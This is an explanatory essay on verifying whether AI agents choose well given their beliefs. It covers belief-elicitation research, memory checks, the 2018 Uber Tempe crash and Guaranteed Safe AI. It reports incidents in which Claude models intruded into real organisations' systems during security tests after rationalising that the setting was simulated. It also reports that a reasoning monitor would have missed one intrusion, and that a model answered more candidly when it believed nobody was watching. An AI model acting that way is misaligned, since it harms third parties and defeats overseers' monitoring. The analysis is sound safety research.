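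Xu and colleagues propose restricting the agent's beliefs so that it can never think the risk of detection is below the critical probability. They suggest doing this through the system's architecture, its training data or changes to its internal circuits, but their experiments tested only written instructions. The right limit depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs they use, an agent that always believes the risk is at least 0.5 will be honest. If the reward for successful deception rises from 100 to 1,000, the critical probability rises to 0.9, and the same agent may deceive.

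### Questions about a learner

A verifier who hears that an agent "will learn" should ask its developers:

- **Which options might it stop trying?** If it could be wrong about them, the developers need another source of evidence.
- **How much does its behaviour depend on the prior?** They can train or run it with several reasonable priors and see whether its choices still differ after a realistic amount of experience.
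- **Can it represent the truth?** If not, they should find out which hypothesis it will settle on and whether that changes its choice.
- **Does it settle at all?** A single test might catch an agent like the seller during a long run of good choices.
- **How much does it remember?** An agent that forgets its failures may repeat them.
- **Who checks its predictions against results, and on which actions?** Good predictions about the actions it usually takes do not show that it is right about the others.
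- **What could go wrong while it learns?** If one mistake could be fatal, the agent needs accurate beliefs about that danger before it starts work.

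## Testing language-model agents, whose beliefs are not written down

To test whether an agent chose the best plan by its beliefs, or whether learning has corrected those beliefs, testers must first know what the agent believes. A checker looks up a BDI agent's beliefs in a data store, but a language-model agent has no such store. It consists of a language model connected to tools. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then writes its next action, which other software carries out. The record may contain thousands of statements from users, web pages and the model itself, and nothing marks the ones that the model treats as true. The symbol B in a formula such as □(B unsafe ⇒ ¬A cross) therefore has nothing to refer to until testers find another way to establish what the agent believes.

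### One refusal, many possible beliefs

The obvious method is to infer an agent's beliefs from what it does. Suppose an agent refuses to delete an old folder. Deleting it would free storage worth 5, but someone may still need the files. The agent should refuse if the probability of a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss, is more than 5. Many pairs of belief and preference meet this condition.

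| Believed risk | Size of the loss to the agent | Expected loss | Choice | Choice if the agent becomes convinced that the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | refuse | delete |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | refuse | refuse |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | refuse | refuse |

The refusal shows only that the product is above 5. If the true risk is 1% and the files are worth 100, the agent should have deleted the folder, but a developer can't tell from the refusal what to correct. An agent that believes the risk is 10% needs better information, while one that correctly believes it is 1% but scores the loss at 1,000 needs its preferences corrected.

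The last column shows how changing the agent's information can help. An agent that still refuses when it is convinced the risk is 1% must score the loss above 500. But the test works only if the agent is convinced. If it ignores the new figure and still believes the risk is 10%, it will refuse even if it scores the loss at 100.

A tester who infers beliefs from choices alone can therefore defend almost any agent. Whichever of the three drugs Jackson's doctor gives, some belief about B and C makes it the best choice. Her choice would count against her only if another option were better in every possible situation, as it would be if she gave a fourth drug that kills every patient. The tester could excuse even that by changing the scores.

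The claim that an agent chose the best plan given its beliefs is easier to refute if one set of beliefs and preferences must explain many choices. But beliefs can properly change between choices as evidence arrives, so someone defending the claim can still explain away a choice that doesn't fit by saying the agent's beliefs had changed. A serious test needs evidence about the agent's beliefs that doesn't come from the choice under test, and scores that the tester wrote down in advance.

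### Three ways to find out what a model believes

Testers can ask the model what it believes, or they can read the reasoning it writes before acting. They can use an internal probe, typically a small program trained to make predictions from the numbers inside the model as it runs. A probe might predict, for example, whether the model takes a statement to be true. Testers can also change one piece of information, rerun the agent and see whether its choice changes.

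| Source | Main weakness | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated belief | The model may leave out or misreport what affects its choice | Its choices follow its statements, and change when the tester edits them |
| Internal probe | It may detect information that the model has but does not use | The probe works on new cases, and altering the signal it detects changes the choice |
| Controlled change of information | A choice may stay the same because of the model's preferences | Nothing else changed, the model took in the new information, and the result recurs over many runs |

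Checking a stated belief against the facts shows whether it is accurate, but not whether it is connected to what the agent does. Suppose the agent writes "this folder is unused" and deletes the folder. The tester can rerun the case with a log showing that somebody opened the folder that morning. If the agent now writes "in use" and leaves the folder alone, its statement and its choice both respond to the evidence. If it writes "in use" and deletes the folder anyway, it is acting against its stated belief. If it still writes "unused", it has misread or ignored the log.

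Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, used all three sources in an assessment of its own models. It warns that a model's written reasoning may omit some of its thinking, and that follow-up questions sometimes bring out different information. The answers can also depend on who the model believes will read them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, more readily admitted that its actions might have caused harm when investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

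### Agents that answer against their stated beliefs

Games with known rules allow a more exact comparison, because a program can calculate what the evidence supports at every step. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used such games to train three small models that read both text and images. In one game, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. If the agent lifts cups 1 and 3 and finds nothing, the cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. Before each action, the agent lists the answers it still considers possible, such as "cups 2, 4". It then either gathers more evidence or gives its final answer.

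Training usually rewards such an agent for a correct final answer, so an agent that guesses cup 4 gets the full reward half the time. Sin and colleagues instead compare each action with those of a "teacher" program that has the exact probabilities and looks ahead. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would take the same action. With two cups left, lifting either one scores about 0 and guessing scores −7.42, even if the guess is right. The only penalty for an unnecessarily cautious step is a small deduction for time.

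This reward applies the evidence-relative standard, whereas rewarding correct answers applies the objective one. The difference matters here as much as it did for the doctor with three drugs. Averaged over three models and three sets of tasks, the new reward raised the share of correct answers by 17.1 percentage points, while two common training methods that rewarded only the result lowered it by 1.0 and 5.1 points.

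The team trained the agents on seven kinds of game, called HiddenGames, and tested them on new examples. It also tested them on two unfamiliar sets of tasks: visual puzzles called Pro-Worlds, in which the agent sees a large picture through a small window, and simulated kitchen tasks called RoboQuest. The figures below compare models that wrote a belief line both before and after training, and each range covers all the models.

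| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent answered when its line named several answers and the evidence was insufficient | 3–68% of such turns | 0.1–2.2% of such turns |
| How often its line matched the evidence exactly, HiddenGames | 47–48% of turns | 41–60% of turns |
| How often its line matched the evidence exactly, Pro-Worlds | 76–82% of turns | 69–75% of turns |

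Training almost eliminated answers that went against the agent's stated belief, but it did not consistently make those beliefs more accurate. The trained agents still acted on overconfident beliefs. In HiddenGames and Pro-Worlds, they sometimes named a single answer as their belief when the evidence allowed several. They gave their final answer on 26% to 67% of those turns, depending on the model and the tasks. Their stated beliefs justified stopping the search even though the evidence did not.

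The agents also misread sufficient evidence. In the games played with objects on a table, including the cups, the trained agents' lines named a single answer in 83% of the games they finished with an answer. That answer was correct 57% of the time, and only 70% of the time even when the evidence settled the question. The overall improvement came from gathering more evidence before answering. At the same level of evidence, the trained agents were no more accurate than the untrained ones.

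The original reward does not depend on the belief line. When the team added a reward for accurate lines, two of the three models wrote exact lines more often in HiddenGames, but none gave more correct answers, so better belief reports don't guarantee better choices. When its line named a single answer, one of them now gave its final answer on 98% of turns if the evidence agreed and on 95% if the evidence still allowed several. Rewarding only the line left that model's accuracy in HiddenGames almost unchanged, at 24.6% compared with 24.5% before training.

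Calling an early answer a choice "against the agent's beliefs" also assumes that the line expresses those beliefs fully, but it lists possibilities without their probabilities. An agent that is 95% sure of cup 2 and one that is 50% sure would both write "cups 2, 4", and answering "cup 2" is much more reasonable for the first. In the cups game the odds are even, and the instructions were to answer only when the evidence identified the answer, so the early answers were mistakes. But some may have come from unjustified confidence that the line could not show. The method also requires a simulator that contains the rules and the hidden answer, so nobody can use it directly to score an agent that answers a company's email.

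### Making the action depend on the stated belief

An agent that writes down a belief before acting may still base its action on something else in its record. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by dividing the agent into two language models. A belief model reads the goal, the previous beliefs and the latest observation, and writes a list of short claims about the situation. It labels each claim with one of seven terms, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "doubtful" to "unknown". A policy model then chooses the action from the goal, the claims and the latest observation. It does not see the earlier history, so it can use information from earlier steps only if the claims include it.

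The two models train together. The policy model is rewarded for completing the task. The belief model is rewarded for claims that are consistent and correct, for using the full range of labels, and for the agent's success. In three kinds of text adventure game, the average success rate with one base model was 72.8%, compared with 58.3% when the same model was trained to output actions directly. With a stronger base model, the averages were 79.3% and 74.0%, although direct training did better on the cooking game, by 75.5% to 69.0%.

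The main advantage for a verifier is that the claims can be edited. If a key is listed as "probably" in the kitchen, a tester can change the label to "doubtful", keep everything else the same and see whether the policy model searches elsewhere. This tests whether the label affects the choice, which a success rate can't show. The policy model may still interpret the words differently from people. Because the belief model is partly rewarded for success, the two models could come to use a claim merely as a signal, like Rakow's car, which acted on a belief without reasoning from its content.

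Singh and colleagues report that the beliefs become better calibrated during a game, citing a fall in the Brier score from 0.40 to 0.28. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. But the score also falls when an agent learns more, and the share of claims labelled "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52% over the same period. If Singh and colleagues used this version of the score, even the later beliefs did worse than assigning 50% to every claim, which would score 0.25.

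Sin and colleagues object that the method judges claims by whether they are true, not by whether the evidence supports them. Suppose the cylinder is under cup 4, and the evidence has narrowed it down to cups 2 and 4. A judge given the answer rates the unsupported claim "cup 4" above the correct claim "cup 2 or cup 4". Training with such a judge can reward overconfident beliefs that happen to be true, just as rewarding results can reward overconfident choices that happen to succeed.

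### When a memory is safe to act on

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and an old note is a written belief that may have become false. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer's address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent may reasonably post routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, so the agent cannot decide whether to check from a score for the memory alone.

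The analysis compares three options: act now, check first, or abstain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong, abstaining carries a penalty of 1, and checking carries no penalty but gives the right answer only 90% of the time.

| | Check confirms the address | Check rejects the address |
|---|---|---|
| Address is right | 81 | 9 |
| Address is wrong | 1 | 9 |

After a confirmation, the chance that the address is wrong is 1 in 82. After a rejection, it is one half. Let θ be the loss from sending the parcel to a wrong address, where abstaining has a loss of 1. If θ is below 2, the agent should send the parcel even after a rejection, because the expected loss of θ/2 is less than 1. If θ is above 82, the agent should abstain even after a confirmation, because the expected loss of θ/82 is more than 1. In both cases the check cannot change what the agent does, so it has no value.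 Checking helps only when θ is between 2 and 82. The agent then sends the parcel after a confirmation and abstains after a rejection, with an expected loss of 0.01θ + 0.18.

| Cost of a wrong delivery (θ) | Act now | Abstain | Check, then choose | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | act now |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.23 | check |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | check |
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.68 | check |
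| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 | abstain |

If the check costs 0.1, the range in which it is worthwhile shrinks to between about 3.1 and 72. The check saves at most 0.72, at θ = 10, so it is never worthwhile if it costs more than that. The range has no upper limit if the check is free and perfectly reliable, because a confirmation then removes all doubt. When the only available check is unreliable and the stakes are very high, checking is therefore not worthwhile, contrary to the familiar advice to check more carefully as the stakes rise.

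These limits depend on the probability the agent assigns to the address being wrong. If the address is really wrong 30% of the time, there is still a 1 in 22 chance of error after a check confirms it, so the agent should abstain whenever θ is above 22. An agent that believes the risk is only 10% will check at θ = 50 and send the parcel if the check confirms the address. It follows the right rule, but because its probability is wrong, its true expected loss is 1.84, compared with 1 for abstaining.

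Wang and colleagues built a program that applies a version of this rule before an agent acts. In their tests, its decisions depended heavily on the probabilities it used. They tried it on 600 proposed actions in a simulated phone environment, two-thirds of them harmful. When the program used the raw confidence attached to the agent's memories, it let through 99% of the actions, including nearly all of the harmful ones. After the team calibrated the confidence on separate training cases, the program let through every safe action and no harmful ones.

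The program did not repeat that perfect result in a second simulated environment, even after the team recalibrated it for that environment. Harmful actions went ahead in 7.9% of cases, compared with 19% without the program, and the agent completed fewer tasks (28% instead of 35.5%). The program also can't check an assumption that it fails to identify. If it checks the customer's address but not whether the customer has cancelled the order, it may approve the delivery.

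### Models that took real systems for a simulation

A dispute about what models believed became practical in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The instructions said that the setting was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits.

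The models described their situation differently in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, where its plan would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. An internal research model treated its targets as simulated for most of the run, then concluded that one was real and stopped.

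Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their conduct fits what their developers intend). On this reading, the models mostly made acceptable choices based on a false belief that was arguably reasonable given their instructions. Anthropic later withdrew this account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude *said* it believed. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, which favoured evidence that justified continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

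Much of the new evidence came from rerunning the models from points in the original records with altered information.

| Model | What the investigators changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It went ahead much less often |
| Mythos 5 | Made it clearer that the setting was real | It acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same |
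| Mythos 5 | Gave unambiguous evidence that the setting was real | It stopped |
| Internal research model | Reran it without relying on the single original outcome | It usually continued the attack |

By the facts, all three models chose badly, since stopping would have spared real organisations harm and cost only an unfinished exercise.

The evidence-relative standard shows whether the models were careless or unlucky. Opus 4.7 had reason to think the company was real and almost never questioned whether it was allowed to attack. The internal model tested whether its surroundings were real but reached a wrong conclusion that most of the results contradicted. For Mythos 5, the investigators showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, and the copies were much more likely than the original to see signs of a real system. This comparison slightly overstates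 the bias, because the copies had none of the earlier context, including the instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction was legitimate evidence, and security exercises often contain realistic details. But that evidence became weaker as signs of the real internet accumulated, and a model that weighed everything fairly would at least have been uncertain enough to stop and ask.

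The hardest question is whether the models chose well by their own beliefs. Opus 4.7 probably did, if it believed it had permission, because its behaviour changed when that belief became harder to hold. At least two explanations fit Mythos 5's behaviour. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 1 to a model, and that the model stops when the expected harm exceeds 1.

| Possible explanation | Believed chance that the setting is real | Score for real harm | Expected harm | If convinced the chance is 60% | If certain |
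|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that it is a simulation | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 60, stops | 100, stops |
| Unsure, but cares little about harm | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.9, continues | 1.5, stops |

Mythos 5 continued when the evidence became clearer and stopped only when it was unambiguous. This fits both the model that cares little about harm and one that would care but explained away everything short of proof, so that its belief never reached 60%. The other evidence does not show which is right. Mythos 5 noted several times that its next step would work whether the setting was real or simulated, which suggests that it made little difference to Mythos 5 which one it was. Its replies to follow-up questions were inconsistent, and the internal probes gave only weak evidence that its statements were more confident than its internal state.

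Both explanations point to serious problems, but the problems need different corrections. A model that explains away evidence fails the evidence-relative standard, even if it would never knowingly cause harm. A model that accepts a substantial chance of harm to finish an exercise chooses well by its beliefs only if we accept its preferences. If we use its developer's priorities instead, its choice is poor even given its own beliefs.

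Stated beliefs can mislead automatic monitors as well as investigators. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the setting was simulated. A monitor with independent information about the network could have checked that claim.

A wider search of about 481 million records confirmed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has not yet examined this incident in as much depth as the other three. The company has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The independence matters because Anthropic has so far been judging its own models.

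Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the setting was simulated, and this time they were right. We therefore can't tell from these runs whether they would stop in a real setting or find a reason to call it simulated.

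## Stating the result and the safety claim it supports

Customers, regulators and journalists rarely read the formula or the test records behind a verification result. They usually see one sentence, such as "the agent is verified safe", and supply the missing details themselves. The writer of that sentence can prevent most misunderstandings by stating the result's limits in it.

### A form of words

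A complete statement includes the agent version, the plans the agent could choose from, the standard for judging which plan is best, the beliefs the result covers, the assumptions linking the result to the safety claim and the evidence for them, and what the team does not claim.

> We checked [agent version] when it chooses among [plans]. It always picks a plan that scores at least as well as the others on [scoring rule], judged by [the facts, the available evidence or its own beliefs]. The check covered [beliefs and input patterns]. To conclude [world claim], we must also assume [linking assumptions], for which the evidence is [evidence]. We do not claim [the nearest stronger claim].

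The version matters because evidence sufficient for one way of realising a system may be irrelevant or inadequate for another, as Kannan and Salado (2025) point out in *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*. They treat verification and validation as ways of building knowledge about a system.

They also warn about contradictions, which can involve the linking assumptions. Suppose a team assumes that its robot's sensor reports every obstacle, that it never reports glass, and that a glass door is in the robot's path. These assumptions can't all be true, and in ordinary logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction, including that the robot never hits the door. A team should therefore describe at least one realistic situation in which all its assumptions hold.

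The table shows three loose statements rewritten. The examples are the inspection robot from Safe-ROS, the ETHAN aircraft agent and the car that may have a cyclist on its right.

| Loose statement | Exact statement | What a world claim also needs | Not claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Verified safe" | Whenever this version of the robot's agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. It adds that belief directly after sending the stop command. | The scanner detects every obstacle within 5 cm and the wheels stop in time (evidence: laboratory runs). A stop request sets the speed to zero (evidence: a proof about a model of the software). | The robot never hits anything, or always stops somewhere safe. |
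| "Verified ethical" | Among the planner's untried plans, this agent picks one whose labelled breaches are least serious by the given ranking. | The labels are complete and correct (not tested). The agent is right about its phase of flight. | The ranking is morally right, or no better plan exists. |
| "Always chooses the best plan" | Of moving right and staying, the car picks the one with the lower expected loss by its own probabilities. A collision has a loss of 1,000 and failing to yield has a loss of 5. | The car's probabilities are within 0.019 of the truth. Its regret is then at most 38. | The chosen plan is objectively best. |

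An exact statement can still be short. For example, "It always tries to stop when it believes an obstacle is close" is short enough for a brochure, and the maker of the obstacle agent could defend it.

### Adding up the risks

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A choice claim can support one part of it. Suppose a car's journey can end in harm only if the car chooses wrongly given its beliefs, acts on a false belief, sends a command that misfires, or meets a hazard that the designers left out of their model. Then

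P(harm) ≤ P(wrong choice) + P(false belief) + P(misfired action) + P(hazard outside the model)

The sum counts a journey twice if two things go wrong on it, and it includes journeys on which something goes wrong but nobody gets hurt. The true risk may therefore be lower than the sum but can't be higher, whether or not the four events are independent.

Suppose a proof establishes that the first probability is 0, tests put the second at 1 in 1,000 and the third at 1 in 10,000, and nobody has estimated the fourth, u. The limit is

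0 + 0.001 + 0.0001 + u = 0.0011 + u

How much the verification has reduced the risk depends on how often the agent chose wrongly before the team found and corrected its errors.

| Wrong choices before the check | Known risks before | Known risks after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00111 | 0.0011 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0111 | 0.0011 | 90% |

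Proving the agent's choices perfect removes most of the known risk if the agent was badly programmed, but almost none if it already chose well. After that, the team should work on the beliefs, because halving the rate of false beliefs would cut the known risks by 45%.

A team that reports a total risk of 0.0011 is in effect claiming that u, the risk from hazards it did not model, is zero. If u is really 1 in 100, the known risks make up only about a tenth of the total. Until there is evidence about u, the team can claim only that the risk is "at most 11 in 10,000, plus the risk from hazards that we did not model".

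The inequality also depends on these four events covering every route to harm. If the robot obeys a bad rule and stops beside a fire, that failure belongs in the fourth term, because the designers left the fire out when they wrote the rule. An objectively best plan can also end badly by chance, and the team has to count that harm under one of the four events, for example with misfired actions.

The team adds the terms because any one of the failures may be enough to cause harm. Where harm requires several safeguards to fail together, the team can multiply their failure probabilities if the failures are independent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two redundant components that each fail at most once in n uses. If their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. A shared cause of failure, like the frost that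 disabled both of the robot's brakes, removes this benefit.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives a real example of how little one term can matter. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. If perfect software removed that share, the failure rate would fall from 50% to 40%. The tool gave no guarantee about the physical landing, or even against a defective transistor in the lander's computer.

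### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The table below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

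| Seconds before impact | What the system took her to be | Where it expected her to go | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no prediction, not in the car's path | drove on |
| 5.2 | unknown object | nowhere | drove on |
| 4.2 | vehicle | nowhere | drove on |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | along the next lane or nowhere | drove on |
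| 2.6 | bicycle | nowhere | drove on |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | drove on |
| 1.5 | unknown object | nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path | recognised an emergency and held back its brakes |
| 0.2 | bicycle | into the car's path | sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The system's beliefs failed first. It never identified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, but its more dangerous mistake was about where she was going. Each time her label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as standing still or travelling along the next lane. It also had no general expectation that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, and could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian and used their observed speed.

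Bad sensors don't seem to explain this. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's earlier positions and included other changes. Uber reported that this version would have identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. Uber ran the simulation itself, but the result suggests that the car had enough evidence and the original software discarded it. The designers had built in a form of negligence, so the system failed by the evidence-relative standard as well as by the facts.

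Whether the system chose wrongly given its beliefs depends on the moment and on the property being checked. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it believed nothing was in its path, and driving on was reasonable given that belief. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it correctly believed a collision was imminent but did not brake. It would have violated a property such as "whenever the system believes a collision is imminent, it brakes at once".

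But the system was following its specification. In an emergency that required very hard or sudden braking, it had to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, not to make it less severe. The system could therefore have passed a check against Uber's own rule. The fault was in the rule, so finding it was a task for validation.

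A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that full braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have been going faster than 30 mph at impact. Correct beliefs several seconds earlier would have helped far more than a better choice at that point.

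The NTSB found no mechanical fault that contributed to the crash, and the automated system reported no sensor or system failure. So a misfired action doesn't seem to have been a cause.

An important linking assumption, that the operator would take over in time, did fail. She was looking down towards her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The system gave her no alert when it began to hold back the brakes. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber had removed another safeguard by disabling Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars might interfere.

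The pedestrian was a foreseeable hazard outside the model. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed midblock, and Uber had trained operators for such encounters. This hazard also caused the false belief about her path, so the event counts in two terms of the sum.

Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and a car did not strike a pedestrian in any of them. But 50,000 trips without hitting a pedestrian would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of such collisions is below about 6 in 100,000 trips. That is compatible with a death every 20,000 trips, though the number of trips could easily have reassured a manager.

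A statement of the system's abilities in the form above might have read:

> Software version 2018.071.3p1, on its mapped routes at up to 45 mph, changes its speed or direction to avoid objects that it predicts will enter its path. If this requires very hard or sudden braking, it first waits one second for the operator to act. The conclusion that the software avoids pedestrians assumes that they use crosswalks or that it classifies them consistently. In an emergency, the conclusion also assumes that the operator is watching the road. We do not claim that the software brakes hard when a crash is unavoidable.

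Anyone asked to approve the tests could have questioned each of these assumptions before the crash.

### Should certifiers accept choice claims?

Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe certification as a negotiation in which an applicant uses evidence to convince a legal authority that the applicant has explored and addressed the relevant safety requirements. They propose choice claims as part of that evidence. Regulators require unmanned aircraft to be equivalent to manned ones, so it makes sense to hold an agent to the standard we set for a pilot. Dennis and colleagues ask whether the agent makes the same decisions as a human operator "given the same information from its sensors".

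The Tempe case strengthens this argument in one respect, because it shows that an assumption about a human can be weaker than a proof about an agent. The usual safety argument assumes that the human in charge will act to preserve safety, and in Tempe she didn't. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

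Choice claims also help investigators locate faults. The NTSB could separate the false beliefs from the braking delay because the system had recorded how it classified the pedestrian and what it planned to do. Dennis and colleagues expect that certified systems will have to make similar reports after accidents and near misses, and suggest that the systems explain each choice by the information they had and their goals.

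The case against this kind of claim is that most people will misunderstand it. A passenger who reads that a car "never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe" will probably conclude that the car is safe. Uber's system could have fit that description for more than four of the 5.6 seconds in which it tracked the pedestrian, because it believed that she was not in its way. When most of the risk lies in the beliefs, a certificate about choices can also lead people to spend attention and money on the choices, which need them least.

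The proposed claim is also weaker than a certifier should want, because it would allow Jackson's doctor to gamble on drug B. Fisher, Dennis and Webster recognise this and list as future work proving that the agent never picks an action it believes is *more likely* to end badly than its other options. That proof would still need a measure of severity, which they also want to add.

These objections are good reasons to reject a choice claim as the main claim of a safety case, but not to reject it as evidence. A certifier who has the whole sum can accept that the first term is zero and then ask the applicant about the other three.

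### Guarantees relative to a world model

Checking only an agent's choices leaves out their effects on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues want to include those effects in a family of approaches they call Guaranteed Safe AI. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

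They argue that testing can't provide enough confidence for very capable systems. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A million safe miles in an autonomous car are reliable evidence only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to such cars.

The resulting guarantee is a claim about the world, but it depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show this with a calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps relative to the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000 steps. The proof does not supply ε, which has to come from evidence about the world.

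They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. At level 0, the assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The check on the obstacle agent resembles level 5, since the property it proves holds whatever the road is like. But that is only because the property doesn't refer to the road, so the check can't rule out a collision.

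Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. He argues that nobody today has a guarantee by proof for any physical machine, including autonomous cars, whose world models are rough approximations. He considers the most serious threats far too complex to model. Predicting precisely what a new virus would do, for example, would require simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A reader replied in a comment on his post that the proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain known pathogens.

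In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that the method moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence from the position paper's side, accepts that no model is a perfect copy of the world but argues that it doesn't need to be. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. The model must allow for everything that could really happen, even if it also allows for much that couldn't. The defence adds that a guarantee need not promise zero failures, since a proved limit of 1% is also useful.

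This reply answers Dickson's demand for exact simulation, but only part of Hatfield-Dodds's objection. The claim that a model allows for everything relevant is a linking assumption, like the altimeter's error bound, and it can be false, but it is easier to defend than an exact prediction. In Tempe, a model that allowed any unknown object to move in any direction at walking speed would have included the pedestrian's path without identifying her. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly propose representing human behaviour as a set of possibilities, all of which the verifier must check.

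Such caution can prevent useful actions, as it did for the car that never made way for an ambulance because it couldn't rule out a cyclist. If the model allows for too many possibilities, the verifier may not approve any useful action.

The defence suggests ways to reduce this burden. The verifier can cover only a short period, after which the system needs fresh approval or switches to a safe mode. A simple backup controller can also take over from the advanced one, so the verifier has to show only that the advanced controller stays in situations from which the backup can recover. Monitors can detect when the world departs from the model. A backup suits a car well because a car can often brake to a halt. It is much less useful for a system that gives advice or publishes a dangerous design, because no backup can undo what people have learned.

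### Choice and outcome in claims about language models

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider specifying a chatbot's choices instead of their results. "Never gives harmful advice" is hard to define formally because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. A developer could require that the chatbot never give advice that it *believes* to be harmful, but a verifier would then have to establish what a language model believes.

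Anthropic's first explanation of its models' intrusions into real organisations was close to a choice claim and had this difficulty. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. Its figure of about 30% for severely harmful actions by Claude Opus 5 in simulated runs is a claim about outcomes.

A safety case can use such a figure without determining what the model believed, as long as it specifies the model version, the simulated setting and the actions that counted as harmful. To apply the figure to real systems, the developer has to assume that the model behaves the same way when the setting is real, which the simulated runs can't establish.
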